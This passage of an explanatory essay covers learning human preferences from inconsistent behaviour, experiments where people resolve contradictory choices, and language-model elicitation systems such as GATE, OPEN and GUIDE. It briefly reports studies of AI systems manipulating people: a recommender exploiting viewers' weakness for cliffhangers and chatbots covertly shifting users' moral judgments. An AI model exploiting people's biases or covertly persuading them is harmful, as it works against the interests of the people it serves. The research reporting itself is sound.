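Scientists usually respond to this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pairing. Running the planner on the goals produces the behaviour, so no pairing can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. Each pairing in the table adds only a few lines to that description, so it is about as short as a pairing can be. A psychologist's explanation has to specify both the goals and the biases, and will probably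 be longer. Reversing the sign of the goals and having the planner reverse it back adds almost no length, so simplicity can't rule out the earlier example of a person who reliably picks what they like least.

This part of the argument is less rigorous than the one-line proof. A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is one character long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore describe their simplicity results as informal or semi-formal, and claim them only for "reasonable" languages.

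We can restore the inference by adding assumptions about the person that do not come from observing them. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. In the student's case, three would be enough. If we assume he generally does what gets him what he wants, we can rule out the second and third rows of the table. If we also assume he cares about the points he ends up with and not about how he answers a question, we can rule out the first row. That leaves the two sensible explanations. To choose between them, we need a third assumption, that one kind of question is more trustworthy. The research on overpricing doesn't supply it, because a price is "too high" only in comparison with something else the person says or does.

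People make assumptions like these about each other all the time. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry and not enjoying it. Another is that a person's moral values should override their tastes. They think writing out a full list would be prohibitively complex.

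Gorman and Armstrong also warn that a system can exploit what it learns about people's errors. In their simulation, a recommender given both a viewer's preferences and their weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers, got viewers to finish 77% of its videos, though they would have been better off doing something else. A recommender that picked the video each viewer would like best had only 46% of its videos finished, but left viewers better off. They conclude that it is safer to learn people's values directly than to learn their biases and work backwards to their values.

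When a system asks people which of their contradictory answers is right, their reply is one more piece of behaviour, although asking seems more direct. Using that reply as evidence of what they want requires assuming that an answer people give after seeing the contradiction should count for more than the answers that produced it.

### Showing people their contradictions

Sarah Lichtenstein pointed out the conflict to the student who had priced the $ bet at 550 points and the P bet at 400 but preferred the P bet. He said that it was "kind of strange" but that he had no qualms. She then took him through a money pump, a series of trades that each seemed fair to him but together left him poorer. He agreed to pay 550 points for the $ bet, swap it for the P bet, and sell that for 401. He had lost 149 points and no longer held either bet, and she could repeat the trades indefinitely.

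The student conceded that his answers were inconsistent and said he might change something, but none of the possible corrections felt true to him. Lowering the $ bet's price to 399 would be "just to make myself look rational", and he said he would not be happier playing the $ bet. He is only one student, but he drew the important distinction between making his answers consistent and finding out which one was wrong.

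Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, ran a larger and gentler version with 596 students at Cornell University. The students chose between imaginary investment plans that would set their yearly spending in retirement, and they saw the same choices in several forms. In one choice, the safer plan gave a 50% chance of $150,000 a year, a 25% chance of $108,000 and a 25% chance of $52,000. The riskier plan gave a 25% chance of $225,000, a 50% chance of $108,000 and a 25% chance of $52,000. One screen showed such plans as two-stage gambles, with a second draw after the first, and another showed only the final odds. Students chose differently on the two screens 26% of the time.

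The researchers then showed students their conflicting choices side by side and asked whether the situations differed enough to justify different answers. Students who thought their answers should match could pick either one. They could also change their minds and keep both answers, or switch both. In separate questions, students whose choices ran in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A) could rank the options or refuse to. Of these students, 237 came back two to four weeks later and did everything again.

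The returning students resolved 46% of the conflicts they saw and ranked the options in 73% of the circles. Over the two sessions, the share of possible conflicts that appeared in their choices fell from 22.4% to 8.4%. The median student went from six conflicts to one, and a third of the students finished with none. When students kept conflicting answers, they most often said that the situations really were different (57%) or that they liked some of the options equally (25%).

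The students' revised choices tended to be riskier, which might mean that people are less cautious than they first appear. Benjamin (2022) reports in the abstract of another version of the study that the revised choices showed less risk aversion. But the full analysis found no clear change in the students' average attitude to risk, and estimated that random error fell by about 70%. If most students were fairly comfortable with risk and their early mistakes made them look cautious, correcting those mistakes would make their choices riskier without any change in what they wanted. The estimate depends on a particular formula for attitudes to risk, so the reason for the riskier choices is still uncertain.

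Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked 110 participants, mostly students, which rules they wanted to follow. These included six axioms, the rules that theories of rational choice expect people to obey. One was transitivity, which rules out circles like those in the retirement choices. If a participant selected a rule, it could be used to make a choice for them that affected their pay. Otherwise they would make that choice themselves. About 85% of participants selected each axiom. The experiment also included the opposite of each axiom, and only about 11% selected these. The opposite of transitivity, for example, would choose C over A for someone who had chosen A over B and B over C.

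Participants then chose between real-money bets designed to tempt them into breaking the axioms. Those who had selected an axiom broke it about as often as those who had not (30% and 24% of the time). The researchers showed participants each conflict between a rule they had selected and the bets they had chosen. Participants could drop the rule, change their bets, do both or change neither. A shorter online experiment with 500 people tested only the independence axiom and its opposite.

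| Rule in conflict with the person's bets | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed bets to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the six axioms, in the laboratory (468 conflicts) | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| Opposite of an axiom, in the laboratory (124) | 33% | 35% | 20% |
| Independence, online (471) | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| Opposite of independence, online (216) | 41% | 22% | 31% |

Most of the remaining people changed their bets but still broke the axiom. In the laboratory, people who resolved a conflict between their bets and an axiom usually did so by changing the bets. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that the original bets were often mistakes.

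### Whether a revision reveals a preference

People may revise their choices because a contradiction embarrasses them. Benjamin and colleagues tried to measure this by also asking students to reconsider pairs of choices that already agreed. Students changed only 1.9% of these, so being asked to reconsider rarely makes people change their answers by itself. But when a pair conflicted, students first read that they had chosen one option in one question and the other option in another. They saw no such message for agreeing pairs, so this comparison can't show how much of the 46% comes from discomfort at having contradicted oneself.

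Their second session better tests whether students were getting closer to a lasting preference. If they were, their final answers in the two sessions should agree more than their first answers did. Students who were only removing contradictions might do so differently on different days. Agreement rose from 68.1% to 72.2%, and from 72.5% to 77.7% among students who saw the same sums of money both times. By the arithmetic used for the kidney questions, the latter rise is equivalent to students giving their usual answer 87% of the time instead of 84%. The improvement is real but small compared with the drop in conflicts, which fell by almost two-thirds. Much of the new consistency seems to have come from making answers match within a session rather than from reaching lasting answers.

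Some evidence suggests that people also correct some of their errors without being told about them. Benjamin and colleagues describe a study by Breig and Feldman, who had people make 25 risky choices twice and then let them revise some of those choices, without pointing out any conflicts. A score for consistency with the standard theory rose from 0.68 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect, so most of the inconsistency remained.

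People may also select a rule because they think the experimenter considers it correct. Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite axioms to test this. The same experimenter presented them in the same format, yet few people selected them. In the laboratory, when people's bets conflicted with a rule they had selected, they were also less likely to change the bets if the rule was an opposite axiom. The difference was similar among people who had selected both an axiom and its opposite, who changed their bets to fit the axiom in 40% of conflicts and to fit the opposite in 19%. The 19% figure suggests how often people will follow almost any rule they have agreed to.

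Online, however, people changed their bets to fit independence and its opposite equally often. They could tell the rules apart when they first saw them, since 75% selected independence and only 25% selected its opposite. But their revisions are no evidence that independence describes what they want better than its opposite does. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that online participants paid less attention. Chatbot users may be no more attentive, and a chatbot that gets someone to agree to a principle and then points out that they have broken it could produce a revision in much the same way.

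People may also have good reasons to reject an axiom. The independence axiom requires that if you prefer one bet to another, you still prefer it when both become less likely by the same factor. Someone who takes a certain $30 over an 80% chance of $45 should therefore also prefer a 25% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $45. Many people choose the certain $30 in the first case but the chance of $45 in the second. They may have miscalculated, or they may value certainty because it spares them the regret of gambling and losing. Benjamin and colleagues review several experiments in which people read arguments for and against the axiom, with mixed results. In one, by Slovic and Tversky, participants found the argument against independence more convincing, even on a problem where most of them had made choices that obeyed it.

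Students in Benjamin and colleagues' study seemed unwilling to correct one kind of contradiction. Some chose differently at a later stage of a plan depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe investment, which the standard theory treats as irrelevant. These conflicts occurred in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end, while every other kind fell sharply. The researchers allow that some of these students may care about what they gave up. They tested one such theory, which predicted that these students would take more risks, but about as many became more cautious as took more risks.

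In the online experiment, people who did well on a test of careful reasoning changed their bets to fit the independence axiom about as often as they dropped it (27% and 30%). People who did badly changed their bets about twice as often as they dropped the axiom (36% and 17%). This hints that people don't revise towards the axiom simply because they think harder, though it is only a correlation. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that people who find the bets difficult may welcome a rule to rely on.

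Leaving a conflict alone is no clearer a signal than revising. Dominance, one of the six axioms, requires taking the bet that gives at least as good a chance of reaching every prize level. It is hard to see why anyone would want to break it, and 90% of participants selected it. But when people broke it, they left the conflict alone 49% of the time and changed their bets only 29% of the time. Most who left it alone had probably not understood the problem or were tired. In a version of the experiment with more conflicts, people left 33% of them alone at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

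People's reasons for revising a choice also don't establish whether they already had a preference or constructed one. Among students in Benjamin and colleagues' study who revised a conflicting choice, 46% said they had made a mistake, which is consistent with having overlooked an existing preference. But 38% said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. The researchers count these students as having come to understand their preferences better, although taken literally, the students were describing a constructed preference.

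Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, looked for other ways to tell mistakes from preferences, in experiments with more than 4,000 people. They checked whether people had misunderstood a bet, asked how confident they were, and looked for the same pattern of choices in similar tasks without risk, where it would clearly be an error. These methods gave conflicting results about the switch between certain and uncertain prizes. The comparison with riskless tasks suggested that the switch was an error, whereas the confidence ratings suggested that the people who didn't switch were making errors. Checking for misunderstandings didn't point to errors in either group, but it also missed many clear errors in the riskless tasks.

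The confidence ratings were misleading because people often said they were unsure when they didn't think they had chosen badly. They were unsure because the bet might not pay off, or because the options seemed about equally good. If a chatbot asks the renter how sure she is about the flat on the busy road, she may hesitate because she doesn't know what the neighbours will be like, which would be a poor reason to disregard her choice.

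## Five-minute interviews by a language model: the GATE experiments

In the experiments so far, researchers wrote every question in advance. A language model can instead write each question after reading the person's previous answers. Li and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this method, which they call generative active task elicitation (GATE), in 2023 and published the final version in 2025. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, interviewed each participant for five minutes and then predicted that person's judgments of new cases.

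GATE is an alternative to older ways of telling a machine what you want. You can label examples chosen at random or by the system, but then you can only respond to the examples you are shown. Or you can write a description, which can cover anything, but nobody follows up if it is vague. GATE lets people answer in their own words and asks follow-up questions.

Li and colleagues write their weighted sum of effort and disagreement as a formula. The elicitation policy (the rule by which a system chooses its next question from the conversation so far) should minimise the average, over users, of:

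α × C(s) + β × A(f, f̂(s))

Here s is the record of what the user said, and C(s) measures the user's effort, such as the number of words they typed. The user's own judgments are f, the system's predictions from the record are f̂(s), and A is the average gap between the two. α is the weight on effort, and β is the weight on the gap. Suppose β is 1 and answering one more question would take the user 20 words and narrow the gap from 0.30 to 0.28. The question is worth asking only if α, the weight on each word, is below 0.001.

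GPT-4 did not calculate any of this, although later systems do calculate which question to ask. Li and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to ask the most informative question it could, and to keep it short and free of jargon. They limited each interview to five minutes and compared accuracy.

### Three kinds of question

Each interview used only one kind of question. In the first kind, GPT-4 invented a case and asked the participant to judge it. In an example from Li and colleagues, the interview was about when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and GPT-4 described someone stealing from a large corporation to feed their family. The participant answered that they probably wouldn't mind that, but would object if the motive was to get back at the company. The answer revealed a conditional preference that GPT-4 had not asked about.

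The second kind was yes-or-no questions, though participants could say more. When GPT-4 asked whether email addresses could include subdomains or special characters, one person allowed subdomains and underscores but not plus signs. The third kind was open-ended. When asked which online communities they took part in and why, one participant said they used Reddit for "the extreme fine-tuning of my preferences" and disliked generic feeds.

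Li and colleagues had first tried letting people talk freely with the model. It sometimes repeated itself, became incoherent or focused so closely on the latest answer that it strayed from the task.

### The experiment

The 388 participants were English speakers in the United States. Most came from Prolific, and some computer science students joined for the email task. Each person used one method in one domain, so each group had 19 to 31 people.

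| Domain | Participants | What they judged afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 183 | Whether they would like to read each of 16 online articles |
| Stealing bread | 121 | Whether it would be acceptable in each of 28 situations |
| Email addresses | 84 | Whether each of 54 strings looked like a well-formed address |

In every domain, a comparison group spent up to five minutes writing a description of their preferences. For articles, two more groups labelled examples from a collection of 160,000 news stories. One group saw random stories, and the other saw stories chosen for variety. GPT-4 then read each person's record and estimated the probability that they would say yes to each test case.

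Participants judged each case once, minutes after the interview. The experiment therefore shows how well an interview predicts someone's next answers, but not whether they would give the same answers two weeks later. It also doesn't show how accurate GPT-4 could have been, because that depends on how consistently people answer. In the kidney studies, people departed from their usual answer to hard questions at least a tenth of the time, but the equivalent figure for questions about stealing bread is unknown.

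### Scoring the predictions

The basic score, p(correct), is the probability the model assigned to the answer the person chose. If GPT-4 estimated a 0.8 chance of a yes, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. Li and colleagues averaged this score over the test cases and subtracted the score GPT-4 got with no information about the person. They repeated the calculation using the record after each minute and measured the area under the curve of these gains.

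The area is larger when a method improves sooner. Suppose one method gains 0.08 in the first minute, reaches 0.10 by the end of the second and stays there, while another gains 0.02 every minute. Both are at 0.10 after five minutes, but the first has an area of 0.43 and the second 0.25.

The p(correct) score also rewards overconfidence. Suppose a person says yes to 70% of a certain kind of case. A model that gives all of them a calibrated probability of 0.7 scores 0.58 on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while one that gives them a probability of 1 scores 0.70. An interview could therefore raise the score partly by making the predictions more extreme. Li and colleagues also used a measure that avoids this problem, the chance that the model ranks a case the person accepted above one they rejected. The general pattern held, but the gains were smaller, especially for open-ended questions, and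 the results varied more.

### Results by domain

| Domain | Interviews compared with no information | Interviews compared with written descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | All three kinds of question significantly better | Significantly better |
| Stealing bread | All three significantly better | No significant difference |
| Email addresses | Only invented cases significantly better | Significantly better |

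GATE did best on articles, where open-ended questions also significantly beat both ways of labelling examples. The email result is less impressive because the written descriptions there did slightly worse than no description at all, so GATE could beat them without learning much about the person.

Some of GATE's advantage came from speed. When Li and colleagues compared only the final scores after five minutes, interviews still generally scored higher, but often not significantly. They suggest that scores rise quickly during an interview and then level off, after which further questions may not be worth the person's time.

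The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning about the individual. A transcript about stealing bread could help GPT-4 predict what people in general think about it. Li and colleagues checked that participants disagreed, and found an average entropy of 0.77 bits per question. A question with that entropy splits people about 77 to 23, so guessing the majority answer would be right about three-quarters of the time. Giving GPT-4 a different participant's transcript would have shown how much of the gain depended on having the right person's answers.

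Participants rated how mentally demanding the process was on a scale from 1 to 7. They found the interviews no more demanding than writing a description, and usually less so, especially when they only had to judge cases or answer yes-or-no questions. The ratings support the idea that interviews can improve accuracy without extra effort, at least when they last five minutes.

### Rules that participants broke

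In the email task, one participant wrote that an address "should finish with .com or co.uk" but later accepted user@domain.edu, a test address the researchers had made up. Li and colleagues say that several participants described preferences that differed from their later judgments, and suggest this as one reason written descriptions lowered the score. They also acknowledge that the drop could be noise, since only 26 people wrote descriptions.

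A precise but wrong rule can make GPT-4's predictions worse than having no information. GPT-4 might give an 80% chance that someone would accept user@domain.edu with no information, but only 5% after reading the rule. If the person accepts the address, the score for that case falls from 0.8 to 0.05.

The participant probably pictured the addresses they see most often and turned them into a rule, without ever thinking that university addresses were invalid. People also tend to overestimate how complete their descriptions are. Those who wrote about articles rated their coverage of the important issues at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterward. For stealing bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

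A stated rule is therefore evidence of what someone wants, but they may not have checked how far it extends. Before relying on the rule, a system can test it with a borderline case, such as an email address ending in .edu. If the renter says she will never live above a shop, the chatbot could ask about a bookshop that closes at five. The email results fit this advice, since questions about invented cases were the only kind that did significantly better than no information. However, each group had only about 20 people, so the ranking of the three kinds of question is uncertain.

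Judgments of cases do not always reveal more than rules, but GATE's scoring treats the judgments as the right answers. Li and colleagues also told participants to follow their intuition when it differed from what they had said earlier. This is reasonable for email addresses, because nobody has a reason to hold themselves to a rule about .com. But people do hold themselves to values. Someone who writes that stealing is always wrong and then excuses a hungry parent may have discovered an exception, or sympathy may have led them away from a principle they would defend on reflection. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, people who saw a conflict between an axiom and their bets changed the bets more often than they dropped the axiom, but GATE's scoring would have counted the axiom as the error every time.

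### Whether the questions change the answers

An interview can also appear accurate because it influenced the judgments it was used to predict. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing the share of people who said yes to each test case after an interview with the share who said yes after writing a description. They found similar shares and concluded that the interviews had not shifted preferences.

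Similar shares can hide individual changes. Suppose 15 of 30 people would accept a case before the interview. If the questions lead five of them to reject it and five of the other 15 to accept it, the share is still half, although a third of the group has switched. The samples were also small. In the bread task, 91 people had interviews and 30 wrote descriptions, so the two shares could differ by up to about 20 percentage points by chance alone on an evenly divided question. Writing a description may also shape a person's views, so the check compares two ways of asking, without a group that was asked nothing beforehand.

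*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows how averages can hide such changes. On a nine-point scale, 53 people rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that secretly argued for leniency if their rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average, and high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.1. Both shifts were still there two weeks later. Because they went in opposite directions, averaging all the ratings together would have hidden part of each shift. Extreme ratings tend to become less extreme when people repeat them, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation.

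That chatbot was trying to persuade people, as were the models in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), which moved people towards whichever moral outlook the researchers had given the models. When Teng and colleagues had people chat about non-moral topics, average ratings did not change. An interviewer that only asks questions falls somewhere between these conditions, because it discusses the moral issue without arguing for a side.

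Language models seem to avoid obviously leading questions. In *SparkMe* (2026), a model graded the questions asked by two AI interviewers and gave only five the worst grade. But a neutral question can also influence the answer. In a survey of 1,800 people for *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025), Barari, Angbazo and colleagues had a chatbot assign people's answers to categories and ask whether it had understood them correctly. It recorded slightly too many wrong categories because some people agreed with whatever it suggested. The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-3, but a better model would not remove people's tendency to agree. If the renter's chatbot asks "So quiet is your top priority?", her yes is weaker evidence than if she had said so unprompted.

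A question's wording can also change what people report without changing what they want. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare short drives in a game with fixed points for coins, moves and reaching the goal. People could judge a drive by the points it collected or by the quality of its decisions. In some versions of the experiment, but not all, changing only the question moved their answers towards the standard the researchers wanted.

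Clarifying questions also affect how people treat the system's next suggestion. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of every three replies broke a stated requirement, for example by scheduling installation in two weeks when the limit was one. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of these faulty replies unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. Across all replies, they also spent less time reviewing, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81. Part of the higher acceptance may be justified, since their replies matched the preferences they had just given, while the other group got one of two options at random. But when the fault concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, people pointed it out only 23%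 of the time, compared with 37% for other faults. A system that treats acceptance as proof that it has understood someone will be overconfident after asking questions.

None of these experiments measures how often an ordinary GATE interview changes someone's mind. To find out, researchers could ask people to judge the same cases before and after an interview and count how many people change their answers. A second group would judge the cases twice without an interview, because some people change their answers anyway.

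### What later models have changed

Li and colleagues also tried Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, and it did about as well as GPT-4 at both asking questions and making predictions. But it tended to stay on one topic. After a participant mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction, Mixtral asked about little else for more than ten turns. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked whether running could help people prepare for emergencies.

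A newer model was not always better at interpreting the answers. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, the transcripts that GPT-4 had collected. Open-ended questions still worked best for articles but no longer did for email addresses. In one transcript, GPT-4 had asked whether an address should contain at least one period after the @ sign, and the participant said no. GPT-4o then predicted that the participant would reject user@domain.edu, but they accepted it. The researchers call the participant's answer noisy, but it may only be ambiguous. If "no" meant that a period was optional, there was no contradiction, and one more question would have shown this.

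Researchers have since trained models to ask better questions instead of relying on a prompt, as in *TO-GATE* (2025). Zheng and colleagues note that commercial assistants increasingly ask clarifying questions without being told to. Better models have made much longer interviews practical, but the longer interviews have not clearly improved predictions of what people choose.

In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, a DeepSeek model interviewed 46 adults for an hour each, and they then answered 25 dilemmas. GPT-5 correctly predicted 40.0% of their answers from the full transcript and 39.2% with no information about them. Guessing the other participants' most common answer was correct 40.7% of the time. Among the 26 people who answered both adaptive and fixed follow-up questions, accuracy was almost the same with the adaptive questions (40.2%) as with the fixed ones (39.4%).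 *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) likewise found no evidence that adaptive interviews predicted consumers' ratings or rankings better than static ones.

GATE's interviews were much shorter than the hour-long ones, yet even on moral questions they led to better predictions than having no information about the person. The scoring may explain some of this, since bolder predictions can raise p(correct) but not the share of exact matches. The topic of the questions probably matters more. GPT-4 asked about stealing bread and then predicted judgments about stealing bread, whereas the hour-long interviews covered ten broad areas of a person's psychology and the dilemmas were not based on them. A second model checked the wrong predictions on the multiple-choice dilemmas. In 85% of them it found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's answer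 over the alternatives, so better reading of the transcripts could not have corrected those errors. The researchers suggest asking instead about past choices that posed the same kind of trade-off as the decision to be predicted. Their fixed follow-up questions, including one about a forced compromise, were a step in that direction but did not improve accuracy.

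## Choosing questions by calculation: OPEN and GUIDE

In the GATE interviews, GPT-4 used its own judgement to pick the next question. A system can instead calculate which question to ask if it keeps a record of what the person might want and how probable each possibility is. This idea is older than language models. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applied it to pregnant women deciding whether to have a prenatal test for conditions such as Down's syndrome.

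Both tests raised the risk of miscarriage, and the one doctors could do earlier was more accurate but riskier. The best choice depended on how a woman felt about a miscarriage compared with having a child with Down's syndrome, yet the standard advice was the same for every woman over 35. Asking each woman for all her utilities was impractical because the decision had 108 possible outcomes and the usual method takes several questions per outcome.

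Chajewska and colleagues treated a new patient's utilities as a random draw from the utilities of women like her. Their program then repeated four steps:

1. Find the plan that is best on average, given the utilities the patient might have.
2. Estimate how much worse that plan is likely to be than the one she would choose if she knew her utilities exactly. If the expected loss is small enough, recommend the plan and stop.
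3. Otherwise, ask the question with the highest value of information, meaning the one whose answer should most improve the decision.
4. Rule out any utilities that conflict with her answer.

Each question was a choice between one outcome for certain and a gamble between the best outcome (worth 1) and the worst (worth 0). A woman who prefers the certain outcome to a gamble with a 70% chance of the best must value the certain outcome at more than 0.7.

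The researchers tested the program on utilities that 51 women had given in an earlier study. It needed 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age, and lost 0.01 to 0.04 of utility. With a stricter stopping rule, it needed 5.9 to 9.0 questions. The first questions were easy to answer because the gambles were usually far from the woman's point of indifference. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, published two years later, describes this work as the main exception in a field that had generally neglected the trade-off between the effort of asking questions and the quality of the decision.

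But the program took its answers from the recorded utilities, so the answers never conflicted. Chajewska and colleagues say that many people answer such questions inconsistently, but step 4 makes no allowance for that. If a woman's answers implied that an outcome was worth more than 0.7 and later that it was worth less than 0.6, no utilities would fit both. Later systems treat utilities that conflict with an answer as less probable instead of ruling them out.

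### Expected information gain

Most later systems also choose questions differently. They pick the one with the highest expected information gain, which is how much a question should reduce uncertainty about the person's preferences. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possibility and the result is in bits. The gain from a question q is then:

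EIG(q) = H(θ) − Σ P(y | q) × H(θ | q, y)

Here θ is what the person wants, and the sum is over the possible answers y. The formula subtracts the average uncertainty that would remain after an answer from the present uncertainty.

Suppose a shopper wants one of ten products, all equally likely, and answers every question correctly. A yes-or-no question that splits the products five and five gains 1 bit. A question that singles out one product gains 3.3 bits if the answer is yes, but the chance of a yes is only one in ten, so its expected gain is 0.47 bits.

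Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023), in *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, used this rule on 150 shopping tasks of ten products each, with GPT-4 playing the shoppers. GPT-4 also proposed eight questions at a time and judged which products fitted each possible answer, and an algorithm chose the question with the highest expected gain. After three questions, this method found the right product more often than GPT-4 did after four questions it chose itself.

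Information gain is easier to calculate than value of information, but it doesn't account for how the answer will be used. A question about gardens can score well even if no flat in the renter's price range has one.

### How OPEN works

Real preferences are rarely a matter of finding one product in a list of ten. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, introduced a system called OPEN that learns how much a person cares about different features. It uses GPT-4 for the parts that need language and a statistical model for the rest. For news articles, it works like this:

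1. GPT-4 lists ten features, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by how much they are likely to matter.
2. OPEN gives each feature a weight, which says how much the feature adds to an article's appeal or takes away from it. Before any answers, the possible values of each weight follow a bell curve centred on zero. The curve is wider for features that GPT-4 ranked higher.
3. OPEN considers every pair of options in which each option has two of the ten features. There are 45 such options and so 990 pairs, and it picks the pair with the highest expected information gain.
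4. GPT-4 words the question and invents an example article for each option.
5. The person chooses, and OPEN updates the probabilities of the weights.
6. To predict a choice between real articles, GPT-4 scores them on the ten features and OPEN applies the weights.

The chance of each answer comes from the Bradley–Terry model. OPEN calculates an option's utility by adding up the weights of its features:

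u(a) = θ·φ(a)

Here θ is the set of weights, and φ(a) lists the features of option a. Suppose someone's weights are 1.5 for science, 0.5 for travel, 0.5 for food and −1 for sport. An article on science and travel scores 2 and one on sport and food scores −0.5, so the person should choose the first 92% of the time.

The update in step 5 is Bayes' rule:

P(θ | y, q) ∝ P(y | q, θ) × P(θ)

After each answer, the sets of weights that made that answer likely become more probable. Calculating these probabilities exactly is impractical, so OPEN uses a sample of possible sets of weights, which Handa and colleagues call personas. It gives more influence to the personas that predicted the answer, fits a new bell curve to them and draws a fresh sample from that curve.

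### How OPEN did with real people

The user study followed GATE's design, but after the five minutes of questions, people made fifteen choices, each between two New York Times articles. Handa and colleagues compared six combinations of questions and predictions, with 39 to 48 people in each. As with GATE, the score was the area under a curve, which here plotted improvement in accuracy.

OPEN scored highest when it both chose the questions and made the predictions. Having GPT-4 choose the pairs to ask about, or make the predictions, lowered the score. People who saw bare lists of features, without the step that turns them into a question in ordinary language, also did much worse, and one reported being "thoroughly confused".

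When GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions far outperformed pairs, including the pairs that OPEN had calculated. This is not surprising, since a choice between two options conveys at most one bit, while a sentence can name several interests. OPEN could not learn from sentences, but its own predictions from pairs were better than GPT-4's predictions from open-ended answers. The study did not test combining open-ended answers with explicit weights.

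The test may have favoured OPEN in two ways. First, it scored each method on improvement from its own starting point. OPEN starts with its weights centred on zero, so its first predictions are close to chance, whereas GPT-4 may begin with some idea of which articles are popular and so have less room to improve. Second, the test asked people to choose between pairs, the same kind of question OPEN had used to learn. Given Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments, we should not assume that weights learned from choices would also predict ratings or what people read.

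Participants also ranked the ten features by importance. These rankings predicted their choices poorly, and Handa and colleagues conclude that people's rankings are not a good indicator of what they prefer. But people may know their preferences better than this comparison suggests, because a ranking leaves out how much more one feature matters than the next. OPEN's own weights also predicted less well when the researchers reduced them to a ranking.

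### What two contradictory answers do to the posterior

OPEN's update is easiest to follow with a single number. Suppose the renter's chatbot starts by assuming that the quiet flat's utility minus the central flat's is equally likely to be +2, 0 or −2. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, she would answer "quiet" 88%, 50% or 12% of the time, respectively.

She answers "quiet". The next day the chatbot shows her the same pair, and she answers "central".

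| Advantage of the quiet flat | At first | After "quiet" | After "quiet", then "central" |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 33% | 59% | 23% |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 54% |
| −2 | 33% | 8% | 23% |

The last column comes from multiplying the chances of the two answers. If she has a strong preference either way, the chance of this sequence is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.105. If she is indifferent, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Dividing each figure by the total of 0.46 gives 23%, 54% and 23%.

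So the chatbot concludes that she is probably indifferent. It is also less certain than it was the day before, since the entropy has risen from 1.27 bits to 1.45. Information gain is positive only on average, and a surprising answer can increase the system's uncertainty. Asking about the same pair a third time would still gain an expected 0.22 bits. If she keeps alternating, the probability of indifference reaches 87% after six answers.

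She may not be indifferent. Suppose she prefers the quiet flat by 2 when she imagines working from home and the central flat by 2 when she imagines commuting. If she imagined working from home the first time and commuting the second, the chance of her two answers is 0.88 × 0.88, or about 78%, which is about three times as high as if she were indifferent.

The chatbot can't use this fact because it has no record of which kind of day she pictured. If each kind is equally likely every time, her chance of answering "quiet" is half of 88% plus half of 12%, which is 50%. Repeating the question would never distinguish her from someone who doesn't care. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls such an unrecorded influence hidden context, and points out that a method that learns a single ranking has to combine the answers from all the contexts.

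The chatbot can find the condition only if its model includes it. Suppose the model has a fourth possibility, that her preference depends on the day, and all four are equally likely at first. After she answers "quiet" and then "central", indifference and the conditional preference each have a probability of 35%. The chatbot now asks which flat she would want in a week of working from home, and then which she would want in a week of commuting. If she again answers "quiet" and then "central", the probability of the conditional preference rises to 70% and that of indifference falls to 22%, because each answer is now tied to a particular kind of week.

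It could also have asked her why she changed her answer. A model like OPEN's would never choose that question, because it can only calculate the gain from answers it can interpret. Her reason matters for the flat search, because if she is indifferent she will be happy with whichever flat is cheaper, but if her preference is conditional she needs to think about how often she will work from home.

### GUIDE: several kinds of evidence about the same weights

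*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) extends OPEN to learn from sentences and stated rules as well as choices. It helps people choose an investment portfolio. Like OPEN, it keeps a sample of possible weights, but the weights apply to dimensions, such as risk tolerance, that GUIDE calculates from measured features of each portfolio. If someone mentions a concern that no dimension covers, a language model can propose a new dimension. GUIDE accepts it only if it corresponds to something measured about the portfolios.

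Every answer updates the same sample in the same way:

new log-weight = old log-weight + log P(answer | person's weights, question)

The log-weight here measures the influence of one member of the sample, not the importance of a feature. Only the probability formula changes between kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Example | What GUIDE does with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Portfolio A or portfolio B? | Applies the Bradley–Terry model to their utilities |
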